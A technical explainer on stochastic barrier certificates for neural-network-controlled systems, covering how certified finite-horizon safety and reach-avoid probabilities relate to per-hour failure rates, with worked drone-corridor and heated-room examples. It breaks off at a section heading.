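# Converting finite-horizon reach-avoid probabilities into per-hour failure rates

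## What do a certified probability and a failure rate each state?

Formal verification proves properties of systems mathematically instead of testing for them. For a machine steered by a neural network, such as a drone or a robot arm, the result is often a probability. For example, the proof might show that from certain starting conditions, the machine avoids unsafe states for a fixed number of time steps with probability at least 0.99. Safety engineers' targets instead limit the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation (PFH), or the probability that a protective function fails when it is needed (PFD). Converting the proved probability into an hourly rate by division requires several assumptions that the proof does not supply.

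### The closed loop and its two probabilities

The proof concerns the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical system it steers, taken together as one random process. Time runs in steps. At step k the system has a state x(k), a list of numbers such as position and speed. The controller reads the state and picks an input u(k), the surroundings add a random disturbance w(k), such as a gust of wind, and together these fix the next state:

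x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) make the usual assumption that the disturbances at different steps are independent and come from one distribution. A trained network with fixed weights is a function from states to control inputs, so the next state depends only on the present state and a new disturbance, and every set of possible trajectories has a definite probability.

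*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, a survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), uses a heated room as its running example. The state is the room's temperature, and the input switches a heater on or off. In one step, a room at 15 °C goes to 26.1 °C with the heater on or 8.6 °C with it off, plus a random term with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C. If the owner wants to keep the pipes from freezing, the safe set is every temperature above 0 °C. The safety probability is the probability that the state stays in the safe set for the whole horizon, which is the number of steps T that the guarantee covers. If the owner also wants the room to be between 20 and 28 °C, that range is the target set. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the state reaches the target set within the horizon without first leaving the safe set.

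Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, put the two definitions side by side. For a run that starts in state x:

- safety probability = P(x(k) is in the safe set for every k from 0 to T)
- reach-avoid probability = P(for some k ≤ T, x(k) is in the target set and x(0), …, x(k) are all in the safe set)

Both depend on the starting state. A certificate therefore names a start set, the set of initial states for which it gives its guarantee.

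### Reading "0.99 over 100 steps"

The certified value of 0.99 is a lower bound on the true probability. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) note in *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* that the exact probability is generally intractable for nonlinear systems with continuous states. Verifiers therefore look for a function, most commonly a barrier certificate, that satisfies a few inequalities which imply that the true probability is no smaller than some value. The true probability may be much larger, so a closed loop with a certificate of 0.99 might fail once in a hundred runs, once in a billion, or never.

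The certificate gives only an upper bound of 0.01 on the failure probability, whereas simulating the room many times and counting the frozen pipes would give an estimate with sampling error in both directions. Any hourly rate derived from the certificate is therefore also an upper bound. A controller with a certificate of 0.99 is not necessarily safer than one with a certificate of 0.95, since the second controller's proof may give a looser bound. Narrowing down the true value requires a bound from the other side as well, and *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on safety probabilities for this reason.

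The guarantee holds separately for every state in the start set. In the definition that Mazouz and colleagues use, the certified quantity is the worst case (the infimum) over that set. A value of 0.99 therefore means that noise causes at most 1% of runs from each starting state to fail, not that 99% of the starting states are safe. This is a strong guarantee because it holds however often the system starts in the least favourable states. The certificate implies nothing about states outside the start set, even those just beyond its boundary.

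A guarantee of 0.99 "over 100 steps" covers the whole run. A guarantee of 0.99 for each step would be far weaker. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting through all hundred would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Without independence, one can only add the failure probabilities, and a hundred times 0.01 is 1, which is no guarantee at all. Some methods start from the short-term statement, so a reader has to check which of the two a paper proves. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a theorem for the next few steps, then gets a bound for a longer horizon by adding up the failure probabilities of successive blocks.

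These results apply to the model. The proof takes the function f and the distribution of the disturbances as given, and the real machine may match neither. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target. Each step takes it 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or 0.01 backwards with probability 1/4, and it stops once it comes within distance 1. On level ground it arrives with probability 1, given unlimited time. The paper then adds a hill that the model lacks. In the steepest version, the robot slips backwards with probability 1 at distance 5. It has to pass through that point to reach the target, so its true probability of arriving is 0, even though the proof for level ground is still correct.

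*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) reduces the dependence on a single noise model by taking the worst case over a family of disturbance distributions. The guarantee then rests on the assumption that the true distribution belongs to that family.

Finally, the horizon T is an integer number of steps, and the room equation doesn't specify whether a step lasts a minute or an hour. Safety is also checked only at the steps, so a state that leaves the safe set and returns between two steps counts as safe. Continuous-time versions, which Xue and colleagues also treat, avoid this by requiring safety at every instant up to a time T.

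### Two ways to miss a target

For a safety probability, one minus the number is the probability of entering the unsafe set, and that is usually what a safety engineer means by failure. With a reach-avoid probability it is not so simple. Mazouz and colleagues compute the chance of success recursively, by the number of steps left. The value is 1 in the target set and 0 in the unsafe set. Anywhere else it is the average of the values at the possible next states, unless no steps are left, in which case it is 0. There are two zeros in that recipe, and they correspond to two different events:

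1 − reach-avoid probability = P(entering the unsafe set before arrival) + P(still safe, but not there by step T)

*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) starts its search for failing runs from each of these two sets separately. A safety case should also treat them separately, because frozen pipes cause damage, while a room that is still at 15 °C when the time runs out is only uncomfortable.

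A system can have a reach-avoid probability of 0 and still never fail dangerously. The robot on level ground needs at least 900 steps to cover the distance and takes 1,800 on average, so with a horizon of 100 steps its reach-avoid probability is exactly 0. The example has no unsafe states, so the robot fails only by not arriving in time. Dividing that failure probability by the length of the run would give a high but meaningless failure rate.

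The opposite error is also possible and is easier to overlook. Chen and colleagues give an example small enough to compute exactly. The state is a single number that starts at −0.9 and is multiplied at each step by a random factor drawn uniformly from −1.5 to 0.5. The safe set runs from −1 to 1, the target set from −0.6 to 0.6, and the horizon is 50 steps. The reach-avoid probability is 0.7708, so the task fails with probability 0.2292. The probability of leaving the safe set at some point in the 50 steps is higher, at 0.2321. The extra 0.0029 comes from runs that reach the target and later leave the safe set, which two factors near −1.5 are enough to cause from 0.6. A reach-avoid probability counts those runs as successes. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) makes this convention explicit. Its construction freezes the process when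 it reaches the target, so the calculation excludes whatever the real system does next.

A reach-avoid certificate of 0.99 therefore gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the probability of danger before arrival. The bound may be very loose, because late arrivals can account for most of the 0.01, and it does not cover the time after arrival. Where lateness is itself dangerous, as for a vehicle that must stop before a wall, both late arrivals and entries into danger count as failures. More often only entries into danger count, and then a separate bound on the safety probability is a better starting point for a rate. This is consistent with reliability practice. The NIST handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* leaves the definition of failure to the engineer and the customer, and describes separate models for different failure modes as often necessary.

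### Survival, hazard and average rate

Reliability engineering describes failure through the time at which it happens. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate h(t) is the probability of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. In continuous time the exact form is h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is now the probability density of the failure time, and the unit is failures per hour. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which is true at this instant and may change at the next. Summing the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and

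S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

so anyone who knows the hazard at all times can recover the whole distribution of failure times, as IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, explains. The same page adds a caution that matters for the late robot: a hazard rate carries no information about how bad the failure is.

Two single-number summaries are in common use. The mean time to failure is the average lifetime, and it equals the area under S(t). The average failure rate over an interval from t₁ to t₂ is

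[ln S(t₁) − ln S(t₂)] / (t₂ − t₁).

A certified probability and a failure rate both omit information about the distribution of failure times. In lecture notes from Auburn University, Maghsoodloo points out that either the survival function S(t) or the hazard function h(t) determines the whole distribution, while the mean time to failure does not.

A single average failure rate can mislead when the hazard changes over time. In a NIST example, a car's fuel pump runs 800 hours a year and wears with age (its lifetime follows a Weibull distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 8,000 hours). About 30% of pumps fail within five years, or 4,000 hours, which is an average rate of 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. But the hazard rises from zero in a new pump to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour at the end of the fifth year. About 3% of pumps fail in the first year, and an engineer who assumed that year's average rate would persist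 would predict 15% failures by year five, half the true figure.

The arithmetic becomes easy when the hazard is a constant λ. Then

S(t) = exp(−λt),

the mean time to failure is 1/λ, and the average rate is λ over every interval. Age makes no difference: a unit that has run for a year is as good as new. The probability of failing by time t is 1 − exp(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. At λt = 0.01 the exact value is 0.00995, at 0.1 it is 0.095, and at 1 it is 0.63, by which point the approximation is useless. In the other direction, a failure probability p over a time t corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(1 − p)/t, slightly more than p/t. For p = 0.01 the difference is half a percent, and nobody needs to worry about it. The assumption that λ is constant is another matter.

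If failure is defined as the first exit from the safe set, the safety probability over T steps is the closed loop's survival function S(t) at the end of step T. A certified probability of "0.99 over 100 steps" is therefore a lower bound on S(t) at a single time, the end of step 100. Because S(t) never increases, the same bound holds at all earlier steps.

NIST states that hazard rates describe only the first failure of a system that nobody repairs. For a machine that returns to work after each failure, such as a robot that someone sets back on its feet, the corresponding quantity is the expected number of failures per unit of time, which NIST calls the rate of occurrence of failures.

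### What the certificate leaves open

To convert that one point into a rate per hour, an engineer first needs the length of a step, which the modeller chooses. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, starts with a system that moves continuously and introduces a time step Δt only in the discrete approximation. A hundred steps last one second if the controller acts every 10 milliseconds, and an hour and forty minutes if it acts once a minute. Over these two durations, the same ceiling of 0.01 gives average rates that differ by a factor of 6,000.

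A 100-step certificate holds both for a closed loop that is certain to crash at step 101 and for one that never fails after step 100. The fuel pump's first-year figure had a known wear curve behind it, but a finite-horizon certificate has nothing comparable. One also cannot simply apply the guarantee a second time, because the state at the end of the run may lie outside the start set.

The last missing item is how often the certified situation arises, which depends on factors outside the closed loop. An autopilot might fly its certified landing manoeuvre once in a two-hour flight, while a warehouse robot makes its certified turn 300 times an hour. If every run begins in the start set, the same certified probability of 0.99 means an expected number of failures of at most 0.005 per hour for the autopilot and at most 3 per hour for the robot.

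## Why does the certified failure bound grow with the horizon?

The 0.99 in a certificate often comes from bounding the failure probability over T steps by γ + cT, which takes little more than averages to derive. The fixed term γ depends on where runs may start. The bound grows by c with every step it covers because random disturbances keep pushing the state around.

### The conditions on a barrier

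A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number, low where the system is comfortably safe and high where it is in danger. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, ask for four properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≤ γ for every x in the start set, where γ lies between 0 and 1
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe x
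- E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≤ B(x) + c for every x, where c ≥ 0

The E in the last line is an average over the next disturbance, with the present state held at x. Only that line involves the closed loop, because the controller, the physics and the noise all enter through the expected next value of B. The other three lines constrain the shape of B.

If a run begins in the start set and later fails, B must rise from at most γ to at least 1. The proof bounds the probability of this increase.

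### Ville's inequality

Suppose first that c = 0, so that the expected next value of B is never above its present value. The sequence B(x(0)), B(x(1)), … is then a supermartingale, and it is never negative. For any nonnegative supermartingale W and any level λ > 0,

P(W(k) ≥ λ for some k ≥ 0) ≤ E[W(0)] / λ.

This is Ville's inequality, which *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) traces to Ville's 1939 work. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies it to systems controlled by neural networks and gives its other name, Doob's nonnegative supermartingale inequality.

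If every game in a casino is fair or favors the house, and nobody can play on credit, the inequality implies that a gambler who starts with 1 coin has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins. This bound holds for any strategy and any length of play.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the full proof, which works by stopping the process. The gambler goes home on reaching 100 coins. Going home early cannot turn a losing game into a winning one, so the average holding after T rounds is still at most 1 coin. Gamblers who reached the goal hold at least 100 coins and everybody else holds at least 0, so 100 times the probability of reaching the goal is at most 1. This argument works for any T, so the same limit holds for all time. The argument requires the ban on credit, because otherwise a few enormous debts could balance many wins.

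For the barrier, we set W(k) = B(x(k)) and λ = 1. A failed run has B ≥ 1 at some step, so the probability of ever failing is at most γ. This bound does not depend on the horizon, so a certificate with γ = 0.01 and c = 0 would guarantee a probability of at least 0.99 of never failing.

### Making room for noise

Requiring c = 0 is restrictive. Jagtap and colleagues note that it presupposes a stable system whose noise vanishes at the equilibrium, the state where the system would settle if undisturbed. A hovering drone does not meet this condition, because wind still pushes on it when it is exactly where it should be. Steinhardt and Tedrake make the same point about robots in general in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*. The difficulty arises at the state where B is lowest. A disturbance there can only raise B or leave it unchanged, so any noise that affects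 B raises its average.

The remedy is to let the average rise by up to c per step. Steinhardt and Tedrake call such a process a c-martingale. Ville's inequality does not apply to it directly, but a small change of bookkeeping turns it back into a supermartingale. Fix the horizon T and define

W(k) = B(x(k)) + (T − k)c.

The added term is an allowance for the steps still to come. At each step B may rise by c on average, while the allowance falls by exactly c:

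E[W(k+1) | x(k)] ≤ B(x(k)) + c + (T − k − 1)c = W(k).

So W is a supermartingale, and it stays nonnegative up to step T. It starts at γ + cT or less. If the run fails at some step k ≤ T, then B(x(k)) ≥ 1, and since the allowance is not negative, W(k) ≥ 1 too. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 gives

P(x(k) is unsafe for some k ≤ T) ≤ γ + cT.

The bound grows with the horizon because the process must start with enough allowance to cover all T steps.

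Steinhardt and Tedrake get the same result by freezing the state when it leaves the safe set. The expected value of B at step T is then at most γ + cT, and B is at least 1 on every failed run, so the failure probability is also at most γ + cT. Their version is more practical because the limit on the expected rise has to hold only at safe states, since a frozen state no longer moves. It also lets the slack vary from step to step, in which case the sum of the slacks replaces cT.

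Xue and colleagues credit this approach to Harold Kushner's 1967 work and a 2012 paper by Steinhardt and Tedrake. The work above is an earlier conference version of that paper. Kushner had the probability bounds, including a sharper exponential form discussed below, and Steinhardt and Tedrake describe his theory as more complete than their own. But he had no general way to find a suitable B. They supplied one with sum-of-squares programming, an optimisation technique that proves a polynomial nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares.

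Robotics papers often use a function h instead, which is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and require that its expected value fall by at most c per step. If h never exceeds 1, then B = 1 − h satisfies the conditions above and gives the same bound.

Ville's inequality uses only averages, so its bound must hold even for very lopsided noise. Cosner and colleagues replace it with Freedman's inequality, which also uses limits on the variance and on the size of an unfavourable jump in one step. This often gives a much smaller bound, but the formula still includes the accumulated slack cT.

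### How quickly the guarantee runs out

Suppose γ = 0.001 and c = 0.0001. Over 100 steps the failure bound is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, so the certified safety probability is 0.989. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 0.101. At 9,990 steps it reaches 1, and the certificate no longer guarantees anything. A controller that acts 10 times a second reaches that point in 999 seconds, which is under 17 minutes.

To keep the bound at 0.01 for a full hour at the same step rate, or 36,000 steps, with γ still at 0.001, the slack would have to be at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per step. In Steinhardt and Tedrake's opening example, the question is whether a pendulum balanced upright stays within 30 degrees of vertical for an hour. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, that is 360,000 steps. A linear bound of 0.01 over that horizon requires a slack of at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per step, even with γ = 0.

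A headline such as "0.99 over 100 steps" doesn't reveal how the 0.01 divides between γ and c, and the division decides what happens later. These three certificates have the same headline:

| γ | c | Failure bound at 100 steps | At 1,000 steps | At 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |

So an engineer who wants to use a certificate beyond its stated horizon should ask for γ and c separately. If the conditions on B do not depend on time, the engineer can calculate the bound for a longer horizon from those two numbers, but could only guess it from the overall bound.

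The search for B also involves a trade-off between the starting value and the slack. In *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) minimise the sum of the two with equal weights, which they call a heuristic and chose to keep the computation manageable. In the linear formula, that sum is the failure bound for a single step. Over 1,000 steps, the formula multiplies the slack by 1,000 but leaves the starting value unchanged, so the certificate that is best under equal weights may give a poor bound for a long run.

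### A drone in a corridor

A small example makes it possible to follow all of this by hand. Let x be a drone's sideways distance, in metres, from the centre line of a corridor, with a wall 1 metre away on either side. At each step the controller halves the distance and a gust adds a random displacement:

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k)

The gust w(k) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. States with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe, and the drone starts at x = 0.

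Try B(x) = x². It is never negative, it is at least 1 at the walls and beyond, and it is 0 at the start, so γ = 0. To find the slack, square the equation of motion and average over the gust. The cross term vanishes because the gust has mean 0, which leaves

E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] = 0.25x² + 0.01.

The expected change in B is therefore 0.01 − 0.75x². Its maximum is 0.01, at x = 0, so c = 0.01. The failure bound is 0.01T, which is 0.1 at 10 steps and reaches 1 at 100 steps, where the certificate is useless.

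The expected change in B is positive only within about 0.115 metres of the centre line. Farther out B falls on average, and halfway to the wall it falls by almost 0.18 in one step. Yet the bound γ + cT adds the largest expected increase found anywhere at every step, as if the drone always sat on the centre line, where the controller has nothing to correct and any gust pushes the drone away from the line. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) criticise the c-martingale condition for this in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*. The condition has no factor by which B may shrink, so for controllers like this one it gives at best a weak bound that "grows linearly in time".

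### Counting the controller's pull

A more general condition does include such a factor. Santoyo and colleagues take it from Kushner, and Chen and colleagues state it in this form for every safe state x:

E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≤ B(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ β < 1.

α measures how strongly the closed loop reduces B, and β measures how much the noise can add to it. When α = 1, there is no reduction, and the condition becomes the c-martingale condition with c = β. For the drone, 0.25x² + 0.01 matches the general condition exactly, with α = 4 and β = 0.01.

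The failure bound depends on the sign of a combination of the two parameters, κ = αβ − α + 1. (Chen and colleagues use the letter γ for it, which here already stands for the starting value.) The probability of failure within T steps is at most

- 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)ᵀ, if κ < 0
- γ/αᵀ + β(1 + 1/α + 1/α² + … + 1/αᵀ⁻¹), if κ ≥ 0

If the condition held with equality at every step, the expected value of B would settle at αβ/(α − 1), where the pull and the noise balance. This resting level is below 1, the value that marks failure, when κ is negative. When κ is positive, the noise is strong enough, or the pull weak enough, to put the level above 1. Santoyo and colleagues separate the two cases directly by this level.

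For κ < 0, a short argument gives the exponential bound. A negative κ means that 1/α is less than 1 − β, so the condition implies the weaker statement

E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≤ (1 − β)B(x) + β.

Now look at the margin 1 − B(x) instead of B itself. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

E[1 − B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] ≥ (1 − β)(1 − B(x)).

So on average the margin keeps at least a fraction 1 − β of its size at each step. This inequality still holds if we set the margin to 0 wherever B is 1 or more and keep it at 0 once the run has failed. The margin starts at 1 − γ or more, so its average after T steps is at least (1 − γ)(1 − β)ᵀ. Since the margin is never more than 1 and is 0 on every failed run, its average cannot exceed the probability of surviving all T steps. The probability of failing within T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − β)ᵀ.

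Chen and colleagues prove both cases differently, working backwards from the last step to show that the formula stays above the exact failure probability at every stage. Applying the condition T times in a row gives the formula for κ ≥ 0. Each step shrinks the starting value by a factor α and adds a new β, which later steps shrink in the same way.

For the drone κ is −2.96 and the resting level is 0.0133. The failure bound over 100 steps becomes

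1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634,

so the certified safety probability is 0.366 where the linear formula had given 0. Over 10 steps the two formulas hardly differ, at 0.096 and 0.1.

When the guarantee is strong, βT is small and the bounds βT and 1 − (1 − β)ᵀ are nearly equal, so the exponential form helps mainly once the guarantee is already poor. Under either formula, the drone has a 0.99 guarantee for exactly one step. Keeping that level over a longer horizon requires a smaller β, and so a different barrier.

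A drone with a much weaker controller faces the same gusts but removes only a quarter of a percent of its distance from the centre line at each step. With B = x², its parameters are roughly α = 1.005 and β = 0.01. Now κ is slightly positive, the resting level is about 2, and the failure bound over 100 steps is 0.79. Without walls, this drone's typical distance from the centre line would eventually grow to about 1.4 metres, so a resting level of 2 is not an artefact of the method here.

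### Why any positive β ends at 1

If B, α and β stay fixed while the horizon T grows without limit, the guarantee eventually disappears for every positive β, however strong the controller. When κ is negative, the factor (1 − β)ᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the failure bound rises towards 1. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0, for example, the bound passes one half at 69 steps and reaches 0.99996 at 1,000 steps. When κ is zero or positive and α is greater than 1, the bound tends to the resting level αβ/(α − 1), which in this case is at least 1. When α = 1, the bound is γ + βT, which passes 1 and keeps growing.

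The bound is independent of the horizon only when β = 0. Both formulas then reduce to γ, the bound that Ville's inequality gave at the start, and a larger α doesn't improve on it. Only a special class of closed loops allows β = 0, and the drone's is not one of them. Normally distributed gusts have no maximum size, and Cosner and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a system with unbounded disturbances eventually leaves any bounded set with probability 1. A valid failure bound for the drone must therefore approach 1 as the horizon grows, but this doesn't establish whether it must reach 0.634 within 100 steps.

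The certificate covers the event that the drone touches a wall at any of the T steps. This event becomes more likely as T grows because every step brings another gust, even if the drone's behaviour looks the same at step 1,000,000 as at step 100. The expected barrier value, which is the average of x², starts at 0, rises to 0.0133 within a few steps and stays there. A failed position counts for at least 1 in that average, so the probability of finding the unobstructed drone beyond a wall at any one chosen step is at most 0.0133, however large T is.

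The walls are also more than eight standard deviations from the drone's typical position, so the bound of 0.634 is due far more to the choice of x² as the barrier than to any real danger. A steeper barrier gives a much smaller bound for the same drone.

The certified lower bound on the survival probability, (1 − γ)(1 − β)ᵀ, falls by the same fraction at every step, like the survival probability of a component with a constant hazard rate of about β per step. This exponential form looks convenient for converting to a rate, but the drone's actual hazard need not be constant, because the expression is only a lower bound on its survival function.

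### Continuous time

Some models have no steps. The state moves continuously, and the noise acts at every instant. Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2019), in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, prove the corresponding bound for such systems. For a single state variable that follows

dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dW,

where f is the drift (the motion without noise), g is the strength of the noise and W is Brownian motion, the condition on the expected rise becomes

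f(x)B′(x) + ½g(x)²B″(x) ≤ c.

The left side is the expected rate of change of B at state x, called the generator of the process applied to B. The other conditions are unchanged, and the probability of failure within time T is again at most γ + cT.

The formula looks the same, but c is now the allowed expected rise of B per second or per hour, and T has to be in the matching unit. A slack of 0.0001 per step at 10 steps a second corresponds to 0.001 per second, or 3.6 per hour. With γ = 0.001, the bound reaches 1 after 0.2775 hours, the same 17 minutes as before. A slack of 3.6 per hour has the dimension of a failure rate and is easy to mistake for one, but it limits how fast the average of B, a chosen function, can rise. Doubling B would double the slack without any change in the drone.

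The exponential form carries over as well. Santoyo and colleagues show that if the expected rate of change of B is at most −αB + β, with β no greater than α, the failure probability is at most

1 − (1 − γ)e^(−βT).

Here α and β are rates, and α is positive if there is any pull, whereas in the discrete-time version α was greater than 1.

Moving from steps to continuous time can change the bounds, even when the system looks the same. Suppose the drone's controller acts continuously, so that the distance halves in each unit of time, and the noise is chosen so that sampling once per unit reproduces the earlier equation exactly. With B = x², the expected rate of change of B is 0.0185 − 1.386x², so c is 0.0185 instead of 0.01. The linear bound reaches 1 after 54 units of time instead of 100 steps, and the exponential bound at time 100 is 0.84 instead of 0.634.

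The difference has two causes. First, the continuous guarantee also covers any contact with a wall between two snapshots. Second, it counts the noise at the instant when the drone is on the centre line and the controller is idle, whereas the slack for a whole step includes only the disturbance that remains after the controller has removed part of it.

Barriers can give tighter bounds than any of these formulas. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, in continuous time, a polynomial barrier certificate for a required safety level exists if the true safety probability over the horizon exceeds that level, even slightly. The theorem assumes that the noise acts in every direction of the state space and that the safe set has a sufficiently regular boundary. Finding such a polynomial may still take a lot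 of computation, and the paper leaves scalable algorithms to future work.

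## How much of the growth is real, and how much comes from the method?

A failure bound can grow with the horizon because the closed loop really becomes more likely to fail, or because the certificate overstates the risk of each step. Usually both happen.

If a closed loop has a constant hazard rate of h per step, its failure probability over T steps is close to hT as long as hT is small. That growth is real. A valid upper bound can't be lower than the true failure probability, and any amount by which it is higher comes from the method.

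For the drone in the corridor, we can calculate both the real growth and the growth that comes from the method. The drone's position is normally distributed because it is a weighted sum of normally distributed gusts. Its standard deviation settles within a few steps at 0.1/√0.75, or about 0.1155 metres, so the walls are 8.66 standard deviations away. At any one step, the probability that the drone is at or beyond a wall is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. Excursions that last two steps are more than a million times rarer, so adding the probabilities for the separate steps gives almost exactly the true failure probability, which is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ over 100 steps. With the barrier x², the slack was 0.01 per step, roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ times the true risk per step.

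The same barrier gives a much tighter bound for the drone with the weak controller, which removes only a quarter of a percent of the drone's distance from the centre line at each step. The bound over 100 steps was 0.79, and a standard random-walk estimate puts the true probability near one half, so most of the growth is real. The linear bound ignores the controller's opposition to the gusts, which is very weak for this drone.

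### A steeper barrier for the drone

The barrier x² gives a drone that is 0.1 metres off the centre line a value of 0.01, as though an ordinary gust had carried it 1% of the way to a crash. A better barrier stays close to zero until the drone is near a wall. Take

B(x) = exp(30(x² − 1)).

It equals 1 at the walls and exceeds 1 beyond them. At 0.1 metres it is 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. The drone starts at x = 0, so the starting value is γ = e⁻³⁰ ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

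The slack requires an average over the gust. If X has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and 2as² is less than 1, then

E[exp(aX²)] = exp(am²/(1 − 2as²)) / √(1 − 2as²).

Here a = 30, s = 0.1 and m = 0.5x, so 1 − 2as² = 0.4 and

E[B(x(k+1)) | x(k) = x] = 1.581 e⁻³⁰ exp(18.75x²).

Subtracting the present value of B gives the expected change:

e⁻³⁰ [1.581 exp(18.75x²) − exp(30x²)].

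The second exponential grows faster than the first, and the expression falls steadily from its maximum at x = 0. It turns negative about 0.2 metres from the centre line. The slack is therefore

c = 0.581 e⁻³⁰ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴,

and the failure bound over 100 steps is γ + 100c ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹².

| | Added per step | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound with B = x² | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
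| Linear bound with B = exp(30(x² − 1)) | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹² | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| True failure probability | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |

Both bounds use the same drone, gusts and formula, γ + cT. Changing only B turns a certificate that no longer guarantees anything by step 100 into one that still guarantees a great deal after a million steps, although the new bound is about 12,000 times too high.

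Making B steeper helps only up to a point. Raising the steepness from 30 to 35 reduces the slack further, to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. At 37.5, however, the expected next value of B is exactly twice its current value at every state. Close to a wall, this means an expected rise of almost 1, so the certificate is useless after a single step.

### What the small number rests on

The calculation uses the normal distribution far out in its tails, where nobody has data. A single gust would have to reach ten standard deviations to push the drone from the centre line into a wall.

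Suppose that one gust in a billion instead pushes the drone 2 metres, to the left or right with equal probability. Such a push takes the drone past a wall from any safe position, so the failure probability is at least 10⁻⁹ per step and about 10⁻⁷ over 100 steps, which is about 18,000 times the certified bound. At ten gusts a second, such a push would occur about once in three years, so a few months of wind records would probably not contain one.

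The change barely affects the crude barrier, because the average of x² depends only on the mean and variance of the gusts. The rare shoves raise this barrier's slack from 0.01 to 0.010000004. The steep barrier's much smaller bound therefore depends on a much stronger assumption about the noise. An engineer who quotes 5.5 × 10⁻¹² has to defend the shape of the gust distribution out to ten standard deviations, which is harder than finding the barrier.

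### The exact calculation behind the bound

For a given model, the dynamic programming recursion over remaining steps that gave the reach-avoid probability also gives the exact failure probability, with no added slack. Let Vₖ(x) be the probability that a run in state x fails within its remaining k steps. Vₖ is 1 at unsafe states. At safe states, V₀ is 0, and each later Vₖ is the average of Vₖ₋₁ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

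A continuous state space has infinitely many states, but a computer can divide it into cells. A hundred cells may be enough for one coordinate, but six coordinates at the same resolution need 10¹² cells.

Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, show that the barrier bound overestimates this same recursion for two reasons. It starts from B instead of V₀, and at each step it adds the largest expected increase in B from any safe state, whatever the current state is. Reducing one error can increase the other. Their example is a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.1, a safe set from −1 to 1, starting points between −0.25 and 0.25, and a horizon of 10 steps. Setting B equal to V₀ removes the initial error, but B then has an even chance of jumping from 0 to 1 when the walk is just inside the boundary. The bound therefore adds about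 0.5 per step, and the certified safety probability is 0. A smooth fourth-degree polynomial certifies a safety probability of 0.8275, which means a failure probability of at most 0.1725. The true failure probability is about 1% by a random-walk estimate, so the polynomial's bound is more than ten times too high.

Methods that divide the space into cells and bound the probability of moving between them converge to the true value as the cells shrink, but smaller cells take more computing time. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove this convergence and show that barriers with a single constant slack don't have the same guarantee.

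A time-varying certificate uses a separate function for each number of remaining steps instead of one function for the whole run, so it can follow V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on more closely. The bound then contains the sum of the individual slacks instead of T times the largest one. Mazouz and colleagues estimate that the worst-case amount of computation rises by a factor of (T + 1)³, which is about a million for 100 steps. The increase may be smaller in practice, because a sequence of simple polynomials can replace one complicated polynomial. In their benchmarks, time-varying certificates with low-degree polynomials often balanced accuracy and computation well.

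### Relaxing the condition at unsafe states

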